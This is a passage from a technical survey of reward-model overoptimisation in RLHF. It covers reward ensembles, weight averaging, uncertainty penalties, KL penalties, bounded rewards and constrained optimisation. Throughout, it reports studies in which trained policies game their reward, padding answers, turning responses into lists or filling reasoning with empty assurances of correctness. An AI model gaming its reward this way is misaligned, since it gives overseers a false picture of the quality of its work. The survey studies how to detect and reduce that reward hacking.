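The formula works with any distribution over rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to get this distribution, but engineers can also train a single reward model to predict a mean and a variance, or estimate how uncertain its fitted weights are. Ensembles require no new theory, but they multiply the compute needed for the reward model.

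In the table, N is the number of parameters in the underlying language model, h is the number in a scalar head, and a is the number in an adapter (a small trainable addition to the model). The fourth column assumes five members and a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| How the members are built | What differs between them | Parameters in memory | Five members at 7 billion | Network runs per response |
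|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Everything learned, from the start | k(N + h) | 35 billion | k |
| Separate fine-tuning | Starting head, order of the data | k(N + h) | 35 billion | k |
| Adapters | Adapters and heads | N + kh + ka | 7.1 billion | k |
| Several heads | Heads only | N + kh | 7.0 billion | 1 |
| Averaged weights | Data order and settings, before averaging | N + h | 7.0 billion | 1 |

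Adapters save memory but not much computation. Each adapter changes the network's hidden states, so the network has to process the response once per ensemble member.

**Separate pretraining and fine-tuning.** Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of several summaries. Summaries picked by the average score of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

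Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Reward models built on different public language models would bring similar variety, but their scores would need a common scale. They might also train the policy poorly, as reward models that started from a different model than the policy often did in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

Coste and colleagues used the option that needs less compute, fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons, each with a different randomly initialised head and data order. Every copy trained on all the data, because less data would have made each one worse. In their gold-model experiments, taking the minimum score or penalising variance across the copies' scores prevented overoptimisation under best-of-n, and also under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty.

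### Adapters that training keeps apart

A low-rank adapter keeps a weight matrix of the original model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built five-member ensembles this way, training 1.25% as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has.

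Adapters that start from the same model tend to end up alike. To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues stacked one thin matrix from each adapter into a single tall matrix and rewarded a high ratio of its nuclear norm to its Frobenius norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, two adapters might each contribute one row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1, and the ratio rises to √2.

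The diverse ensemble ranked 72.0% of test pairs correctly on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned reward model. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller reward model, all three scored within 0.3 points of each other. Zhai and colleagues also report lower calibration errors, but the values are all close to 0.5. By the usual measure, a model that gave even odds on every pair would have an error of about 0.2, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the predicted probabilities can be trusted.

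The diversity term had a larger effect on how disagreement changed during policy training. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50 nats, which made it hard to tell good new responses from those of an overoptimised policy. With the diverse adapters, disagreement kept rising gradually as the KL divergence increased.

For the policy's reward, Zhai and colleagues used

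mean − β₂ · (u − ū)

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores, ū is its average over all responses seen so far, and β₂ sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting ū means that a response loses reward only if the members disagree about it more than usual. On summaries, policies trained on the mean alone still overoptimised, while over four seeds the penalty removed the fall in gold reward. The proxy reward ended lower, which is what one would expect if the penalty also discourages good responses that happen to be unfamiliar. Zhai and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the extra time that the nuclear norm takes to compute.

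Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, found little difference between the mean and a similar penalty. They used three adapters and no diversity term, so the disagreement in their ensemble may have been less informative. They also found that adapters worked badly on a language model that had never learned to predict rewards, so they first fine-tuned the whole model with three heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters and heads on another.

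### Several heads on one network

An even smaller ensemble shares the entire network and gives each member only a separate scalar head. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran PPO for 15 epochs, long enough for a policy trained on a single reward model to overoptimise, and measured the gold reward with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The policy trained with the three heads reached a gold reward similar to one trained with three separate reward models. The three-headed model needed one epoch of training, compared with three for each separate model.

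Heads on the same network can give a feature different weights, but they all rely on that network to detect it. If the network represents a confident falsehood and a confident truth in the same way, every head will score them alike. In earlier work on summaries by Gleave and Irving, the uncertainty from such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues cite this result but suggest that their own open-ended questions may suit the method better. They also suspect that using many more than three heads would add more noise than useful variety.

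Zhang and colleagues compared adapters with shared-network heads, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. After PPO, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench and the one trained with heads scored 4.20 ± 0.10, so the gap is about as large as its measurement error. Their table also lists 4.16 for separate reward models, but they write that they could not fit separate models in memory during PPO, so it is unclear what that figure measures. In best-of-n, where they could run all three designs, adapters and separate models did equally well and both beat the shared-network heads.

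### Average the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merge the members into one model before policy training begins. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, with a scalar head that has already had some training on frozen features.
2. Fine-tune each one on the same comparisons, with a different data order, learning rate and dropout rate. The starting points can also be different checkpoints from one supervised fine-tuning run.
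3. Average each weight across all the models.

Averaging the weights of two reward models works because their shared pretraining keeps them close enough after fine-tuning that the averaged model is at least as accurate as the two are on average. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues confirmed the accuracy result on summaries from policies that were absent from the training data.

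Averaging weights also suppresses accidental features more strongly than averaging scores does. In a simple reward model with two layers, the first detects features and the second weighs them. If each training run learns a given feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the weights scales the feature by p in each layer, so its overall weight is proportional to p². A feature that 90% of runs learn then counts 81 times as much as one that 10% of runs learn, instead of nine times. Memorised labelling mistakes tend to differ from run to run, so their influence shrinks the most.

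To test this, Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the score-averaged model. It was also more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, but by less than one percentage point. The p² rule assumes features are independent and each run learns a feature either completely or not at all, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

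The difference in policy training was much larger. A policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking but did not raise the peak win rate, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. The judge was the same PaLM language model that labelled the training comparisons, so the result shows better agreement with that model and not necessarily with people. Because of computing limits, the score-averaging ensemble had only two members, so the experiments do not compare the six-model average with six models scoring separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) merges the specialised parts of a mixture-of-experts reward model, which would otherwise score more slowly because it has to choose among the parts for each input.

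A merged model gives only one score, so a team can't take the minimum of several scores or penalise disagreement between them. A bias that every run learns also survives the merge, because p is then 1 and so is p². Ramé and colleagues give the example of a preference for longer summaries. The original reward models are still available after the merge, so a team can train the policy against the merged model and, every few hundred steps, score a small sample of responses with the originals to see whether they have begun to disagree.

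## Judge how far ensembles help

An ensemble filters out only the errors that its members don't share. The two main studies of how much this helps are both from 2023. In one, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation. In the other, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced it, but that policies still learned to exploit errors that every member shared.

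### Five reward models against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers also made a version of the dataset with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The five proxies were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model and ranked between 60% and 75% of validation pairs correctly.

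The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. When the ensemble's rewards were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, the gold reward never fell in that range. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher when some labels were flipped. Taking the plain mean also improved on a single model, but with flipped labels the gold reward eventually fell.

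Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a score with no fixed zero. With flipped labels, the response chosen by the ensemble's minimum score beat a single model's choice on 58.3% of prompts, compared with 57.8% for the mean. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the mean won on 72.3% and the variance penalty on 73.8%. Most of the benefit in best-of-n therefore came from using five models, and the two pessimistic methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, added little.

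Pessimism mattered more under PPO. Over 3,000 training steps with no KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance reduced the fall in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the fall with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With the 1.3-billion-parameter proxy reward models and flipped labels, the policy trained with the variance penalty won 63.1% of comparisons against single-model policies, and the one trained on the ensemble's mean won 56.2%, each with a standard deviation of about three points.

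The variance between the members' scores helps explain this difference. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5-fold in training on the mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. The policy trained on the mean had drifted towards responses that the members scored less consistently.

The result held with 35% of labels flipped, and with 10,000 PPO steps at the same small KL coefficient. An ensemble of four did about as well as one of five, and noticeably better than one of three.

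### Equally accurate models that choose differently

One of the 44-million-parameter proxies had the highest validation loss of the five and did not overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. This is an example of underspecification, in which models that agree on held-out data disagree on new kinds of data. Eisenstein and colleagues measured it on a larger scale by fine-tuning each of their five separately pretrained T5 models five times at each of three sizes, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. Two of the tasks, Reddit summaries and conversations with an assistant, used human preference labels. The third was news summaries, scored on whether the article supports them.

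The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on validation data. At 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

When two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the best of the same 16 responses, they made the same choice only 40% of the time for summaries and 44% for conversations. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed 57% and 55% of the time. Random choices would agree 6% of the time.

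Part of the reward gained by optimisation is therefore specific to the reward model that chose the outputs. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining. It fell to 1.68 points, about a quarter less than the original gain, when scored by equally accurate models with different pretraining seeds. Larger reward models did not close this gap.

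PPO training made the reward models disagree more and more about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

### How much the ensembles gained on human preferences

In best-of-n, using an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models instead of a single model helped less on conversations than on Reddit summaries, where it raised the win rate from 85.3% to 90%. On conversations, with 32 samples, responses chosen by the ensemble beat the starting policy's in 81.6% of comparisons, compared with 80.5% for five models that shared their pretraining and 77.9% for one model.

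The plain mean did best in both cases. For the separately pretrained models on Reddit summaries, the minimum was the worst of the four rules tested, at 88.3%. Hahami and colleagues explain that the minimum discards every score except the lowest, which can hurt when an ensemble is small or its members are alike. Pessimistic rules were slightly ahead only on summaries with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters. The proxies in the main gold-model tests were smaller still, so both studies are consistent with the idea that pessimism helps most when the individual models are poor.

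In best-of-n, an ensemble performed about as well as one larger reward model of similar total size. Five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters, 3.9 billion in total, had a win rate of 85.0% on Reddit summaries, compared with 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On conversations, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 79.2% against 77.9%. Under PPO, the ensemble could have a larger advantage. With the weakest KL penalty on summaries, its policy reached a gold reward of 2.04, compared with 1.73 for the larger model's policy.

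The next table shows how weakening the KL penalty affected PPO on conversations. The reward models had 220 million parameters, the ensembles averaged their members' rewards, and a much larger T5 reward model supplied the gold reward.

| KL coefficient | One reward model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
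| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Separate pretraining raised the peak gold reward and let the policy move further before reaching it, but the gold reward still fell afterwards. With reward models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, it did not fall for the separately pretrained ensembles.

That better result may be partly due to the judge, because the large T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2 as a judge, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still beat single reward models in that evaluation, but the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved further from its starting point.

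### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues read the policies' outputs and found problems that the average scores had partly hidden. They had trained these policies on the mean of five separately pretrained reward models, each with 770 million parameters.

After PPO, roughly 50% of the conversation policy's responses were lists. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses, so checking the dataset would not have revealed a bias towards them. Three of the five ensemble members, each used alone as the reward model, also produced policies that reached about 50%, so taking the median of the members' rewards would probably not have helped. Taking the minimum might have, but the published curves cover only the mean.

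On Reddit summaries, the policy's output doubled in length, and so did the longest passage it copied from the post. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both preferences.

Training for factual consistency instead made the news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source. None of the reward models prevented this, and ensembles did only slightly better than single models. Separate pretraining made little difference.

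### Why members can agree far from their data

Disagreement between ensemble members is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, where small differences in training can change which response scores higher. Far from the training data, disagreement can greatly understate the uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

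An invented example shows how this defeats the pessimistic rules. Suppose labellers compared responses that differed by about 50 tokens and rightly preferred the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per 100 extra tokens. The policy then writes 1,000 tokens of worthless padding.

The five scores rise by 8 to 12 points, which raises the mean by 10, the minimum by 8, and the mean minus the standard deviation by 8.6. Disagreement and reward both grow with length, so subtracting the standard deviation removes only 14% of the gain at any length. The variance penalty eventually does better because variance grows with the square of the length. With a penalty weight of 0.5, however, padding keeps raising the score until the response is 5,000 tokens too long.

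Adding more members of the same kind would not change this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models brings the trained policy closer to the one that the gold reward would produce. The rate depends on the distance between the average score and the gold reward on the reference policy's responses, and a bias that every member shares keeps that distance above zero.

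### Why the two studies disagree

The labels are probably the main reason. Ensembles are well suited to removing the effects of randomly flipped labels, because each training run memorises different ones. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that ensembles helped more with flipped labels than with clean ones. But human labels also contain consistent preferences, such as one for slightly longer summaries, and every member of the ensemble learns them. Such preferences cannot count as errors in a gold-model experiment, where a policy that writes only lists looks successful if the gold model scores lists highly.

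The five proxies in the gold-model experiment shared their pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker design. That should have made the results worse, so the difference in diversity cannot explain why they looked better.

Training length may explain a little of the difference. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, roughly to convergence, whereas the gold-model curves follow policies during shorter runs. A policy that is still learning may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses at a given KL divergence, including those that exploit the reward model. However, the ensembles stayed stable in the 10,000-step run, which partly weakens this explanation.

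The studies also looked for different things. Coste and colleagues mainly asked whether the gold reward fell, but they also printed some responses. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The ensemble policies repeated themselves less, but the one trained on the minimum put the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles to the east. The airport is about 14 miles south of the city centre. One prompt and a small language model prove little, but the ensemble policies evidently could give false answers even when the gold reward was stable.

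The more cautious verdict is the better guide for a team that works with human labels. The gold-model results are still a good reason to use an ensemble when labels are noisy and the individual reward models are small.

### Penalise unfamiliar responses directly

If reward models can agree on text unlike anything they have seen, one remedy is to measure how unfamiliar the text is. *From Curiosity to Caution*, from April 2026, does this for best-of-n with a single reward model:

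1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy and run them through the frozen reward model.
2. Train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's hidden state for each response.
3. For a new response, subtract λ times the predictor's squared error from the reward, after putting both on a common scale.

The predictor is accurate only on responses like those it trained on. In the padding example, its error should be large because its training data included nothing like 1,000 tokens of padding, even though all five reward models agree on the score. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified linear case, in which the reward model is wrong only about the unfamiliar features of a response.

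The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and up to 512 samples per question. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard has a mix of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any sample size, followed by the percentage at 512 samples.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
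|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the drop on GSM8K. But the method in the last row, which ignores the reward and picks the most familiar response, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding odd responses. The reward model added about one point on familiar problems and made results worse on unfamiliar ones.

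In one of the paper's examples, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first place among 1,000 responses to 996th. In another, it moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. Only the short answer followed the required format, so some of the gain may come from formatting, which matters when a program grades the answers.

The prediction target made a large difference. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of an untrained random network instead of the reward model's hidden state, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. The predictor also had to be fairly weak. Full-sized predictors had about half the error of the lightweight ones but gave slightly worse selections, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses.

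This method treats every unusual response as suspect, including an unusually good one, and it cannot detect a bias that already affects familiar responses. The paper tests it only for selecting among finished responses, whereas a policy in training could learn to write text that is both familiar to the predictor and overrated by the reward model. The main comparisons leave out ensembles, which the paper describes as impractical because a good reward model costs about as much to train as a language model.

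In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, but they use uncertainty while the policy trains. Their reward model predicts a range of plausible rewards for each response, and a wide range means the score is unreliable. They use a separate set of labelled responses to set the width of the ranges so that they contain the true reward at a chosen rate. GRPO then gives less weight to responses with uncertain rewards.

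Pan and colleagues give an example with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good response scores 8 and a padded one 20, which raises the group's average to 9. Ordinary GRPO discourages the good response, with a weight of −0.15, and strongly encourages the padded one, with a weight of 1.66. On three datasets, they report less reward hacking than with ordinary GRPO. However, their guarantee about the ranges assumes that new responses resemble the labelled set, and that assumption becomes less safe as policy training continues. The predicted range could be too narrow on unfamiliar text, just as the disagreement in an ensemble can be too small.

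### Tests on current models

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test ensembles on current models, and their experiments are small. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) come closest to a full training run in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued and the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to fill its reasoning with empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

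They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. Averaging log probabilities was already somewhat pessimistic, because it gives a low probability extra weight. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it 0.31. The policy still found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators rated highly, even though the evaluators came from different companies and were pretrained on different data.

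Outside information largely prevented the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single evaluator and included the correct answer in its prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. Supplying these few answers helped more than adding three evaluators. However, the evaluators were general language models answering a question rather than reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores may be harder to raise with assurances.

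Afrin and Shihab tested trained reward models in August 2026, but only with best-of-n and a weak 360-million-parameter policy. The policy generated 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct solution. The best single reward model picked a correct solution for 9 problems, the mean of five models for 12, and the minimum and the variance-based penalty for 13 each. These differences are too small to tell the rules apart. The ensemble's advantage, averaged over all the possible single models, was 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A small DPO pilot with three seeds was inconclusive.

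*RewardUQ* covers the largest models, up to 32 billion parameters, but trains no policies. It compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters and two single-model methods by how often they are confidently right or confidently wrong about the pairs in RewardBench. No method was best in every case, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The larger models also tended to be overconfident, which reduced the benefit of their size. RewardBench's pairs are fixed, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would stay reliable when a policy is optimised against them.

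None of these studies both trains a large, current policy against several trained reward models and has people judge the result. The evidence that ensembles improve policy training still comes mostly from models from 2023 and 2024.

A team can estimate in advance whether its own ensemble is worth using. It can collect a few hundred responses from a policy already trained against one of the reward models, score them with every candidate member and a trusted judge, and measure how strongly the members' errors correlate. An ensemble of k members with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent members. In the Afrin and Shihab experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.8 independent members.

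The judge's mistakes distort this estimate. Subtracting a noisy judgement from every member's score adds the same error to all of them, so the members look more alike than they are. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two judges whose errors are independent. They measure each member's errors against each judge, then compute the covariance between the two sets of measurements, which cancels out the judges' separate errors. Such judges are hard to find for open-ended prompts. Two that they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them judged quality poorly on the latter. A team would need people to judge those prompts.

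## Limit the optimisation, watch the run and renew the reward model

Combining the scores of several reward models cannot remove errors that all of them share, so policy training also needs limits. The usual limit is a KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β. Even the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested under PPO needed a small KL penalty to stop the gold reward from falling.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

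Gao and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a reward model of the same size, varying the strength of the KL penalty, β. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle earlier on that curve, much like stopping it early. At a given divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

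Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on the size of each update also slows the growth of the divergence. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

The penalty still affects where a run ends up. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1, the proxy reward fell and the policy won more comparisons. Early stopping would have the same effect on a run that had gone past its peak. A team has to choose β before training, but it can choose a stopping point afterwards by comparing saved checkpoints. A moderate penalty is still useful as a safety margin, because a policy that settles near its peak degrades less if nobody checks the run for a while.

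### When rare errors are huge

A KL penalty works only if the policy can't gain much reward without moving far from the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition fails when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose that all the reference policy's responses are equally good and that their scores differ only by error. One response in t³ scores above t, so one in a thousand scores above 10 and one in a million scores above 100. A new policy behaves exactly like the old one, except that it writes responses scoring above t a fraction 1/t of the time. This raises its average score by at least one point, since t × 1/t = 1. If p is the old share of such responses and q is the new share, the divergence is

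q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for errors with a light tail, where the old share is e⁻ᵗ.

| t | New share above t | Divergence with a heavy tail (nats) | Divergence with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less and less divergence as t grows. A policy can gain ten points by writing such responses ten times as often, and the divergence required still shrinks towards zero. However large β is, some policy of this kind gains more in score than it loses to the divergence penalty, although its responses are no better than before.

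The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and it will almost never sample a response with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues also think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises the gold reward without limit. Independence is a strong condition. In an example based on one of theirs, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, those within 1 of the average. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then nearly always belong to middling responses with large errors, so the quality of the top-scoring responses can't keep rising. (Kwa and colleagues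 give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because the highest scores favour the best of the middling responses.)

They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were light-tailed for the smaller model and ambiguous for Starling. A search for inputs that Starling overrates also found nothing dangerous. The highest-scoring input was 1.9 points above the average, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that training it to do so 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

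This evidence comes from two older models and a limited search. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If they are, the falls in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured must come from errors that depend on quality, and the KL penalty is not guaranteed to protect against those.

### Bound the reward

Limiting the reward of each response rules out the heavy-tail problem, because no reward can then be large enough to make up for a response being rare. It also makes PPO more stable. PPO's value function (the critic) learns by minimising squared errors. When a few rewards are huge, they dominate those errors, the critic's predictions become unreliable, and the policy makes large updates in poor directions.

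Fu and colleagues propose that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is the reference policy's response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 point increases the reward by 0.23, whereas raising it from 3 to 6 points adds only 0.045. Subtracting the reference score also removes any offset that the reward model adds to all scores for a prompt.

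They compared this with other treatments of the reward, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy, one epoch of PPO and a KL coefficient of only 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 judged the final policies on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the policy that PPO started from.

| Reward used in PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3.5 times |
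| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled with its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1.3 times |
| ODIN's quality head | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
| WARM's averaged reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |

Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so the upper limit rose with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed upper limit did reduce reward hacking. Relying on ODIN alone is risky, because the policy's answers became four times as long even though ODIN's quality head is meant to ignore length.

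The unchanged score did so badly because the table shows the end of each run, long after the peak. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint. It keeps the policy near its peak for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. When they trained for a second epoch, the win rates of the min-max and WARM policies declined, while that of the policy trained with Preference as Reward held up.

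They prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is PPO's discount factor. This adds little, because the limit is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999. The critic's measured loss, which was smaller and steadier, is better evidence.

The benefit of bounding the reward also depends on the algorithm and the model. On dialogue data, ordinary PPO with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy collapsed after about 2,600 steps and its win rate fell to zero, while the bounded reward kept training stable. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, training did not collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, which has no critic, the effect was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy ended at a win rate of 0.62 with the bounded reward and 0.52 without it, but DPO reached 0.74 on the same data. For Qwen3 under GRPO, the unbounded reward did slightly better (0.84 against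 0.81).

A team that adopts a bounded reward has to retune β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This limit is about 7 at β = 0.5, but at the 0.005 used here it is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to restrict the policy in practice.

### Hold each reward at the level where it stops helping

Many training runs add up several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for safety, and each may stop being a good guide at a different level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call that level the reward's proxy point. Their method raises each reward to its proxy point and keeps it there, while otherwise keeping the policy as close as possible to its starting point. In its most successful form, the objective is

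maximise −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ ξᵢ(Rᵢ − θᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the average of reward i and θᵢ is its proxy point. The weight ξᵢ changes throughout training. It rises while Rᵢ is below θᵢ and falls while Rᵢ is above it. If the reward stays too high, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the reward back down.

They tested this on everyday dialogue with GPT-2 and two automatic rewards, one for word overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. They used an average of other text metrics in place of human judgement. After the same number of preliminary runs, the constrained policies scored higher than PPO with the best fixed weights and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long.

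The thresholds need to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the policy level off at a lower quality, and setting them 10% too high brought overoptimisation back. Proxy points also shift when rewards are correlated, so measuring them one reward at a time gave worse results than measuring them together. Finding the proxy points takes either several complete runs or a search during one long run, and both require repeated access to a trusted judge.

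*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model as a baseline. The researchers trained several policies without a KL penalty, compared their proxy and gold scores, and used the most cautious proxy point. With a single reward, the constraint is effectively a target score at which optimisation stops.

Alternating updates of the policy and the weights can circle around the solution, so the usual theoretical guarantee applies to the average of the policies during training, not to the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for constrained RLHF, although its constraints set minimum levels for each objective instead of levels at which to stop optimising.

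### Discount updates that a small change would reverse

In GRPO and similar methods, a reward model error does the most harm when it puts a response on the wrong side of its group's average, because training then moves the response's probability in the wrong direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate how easily each response could change sides.

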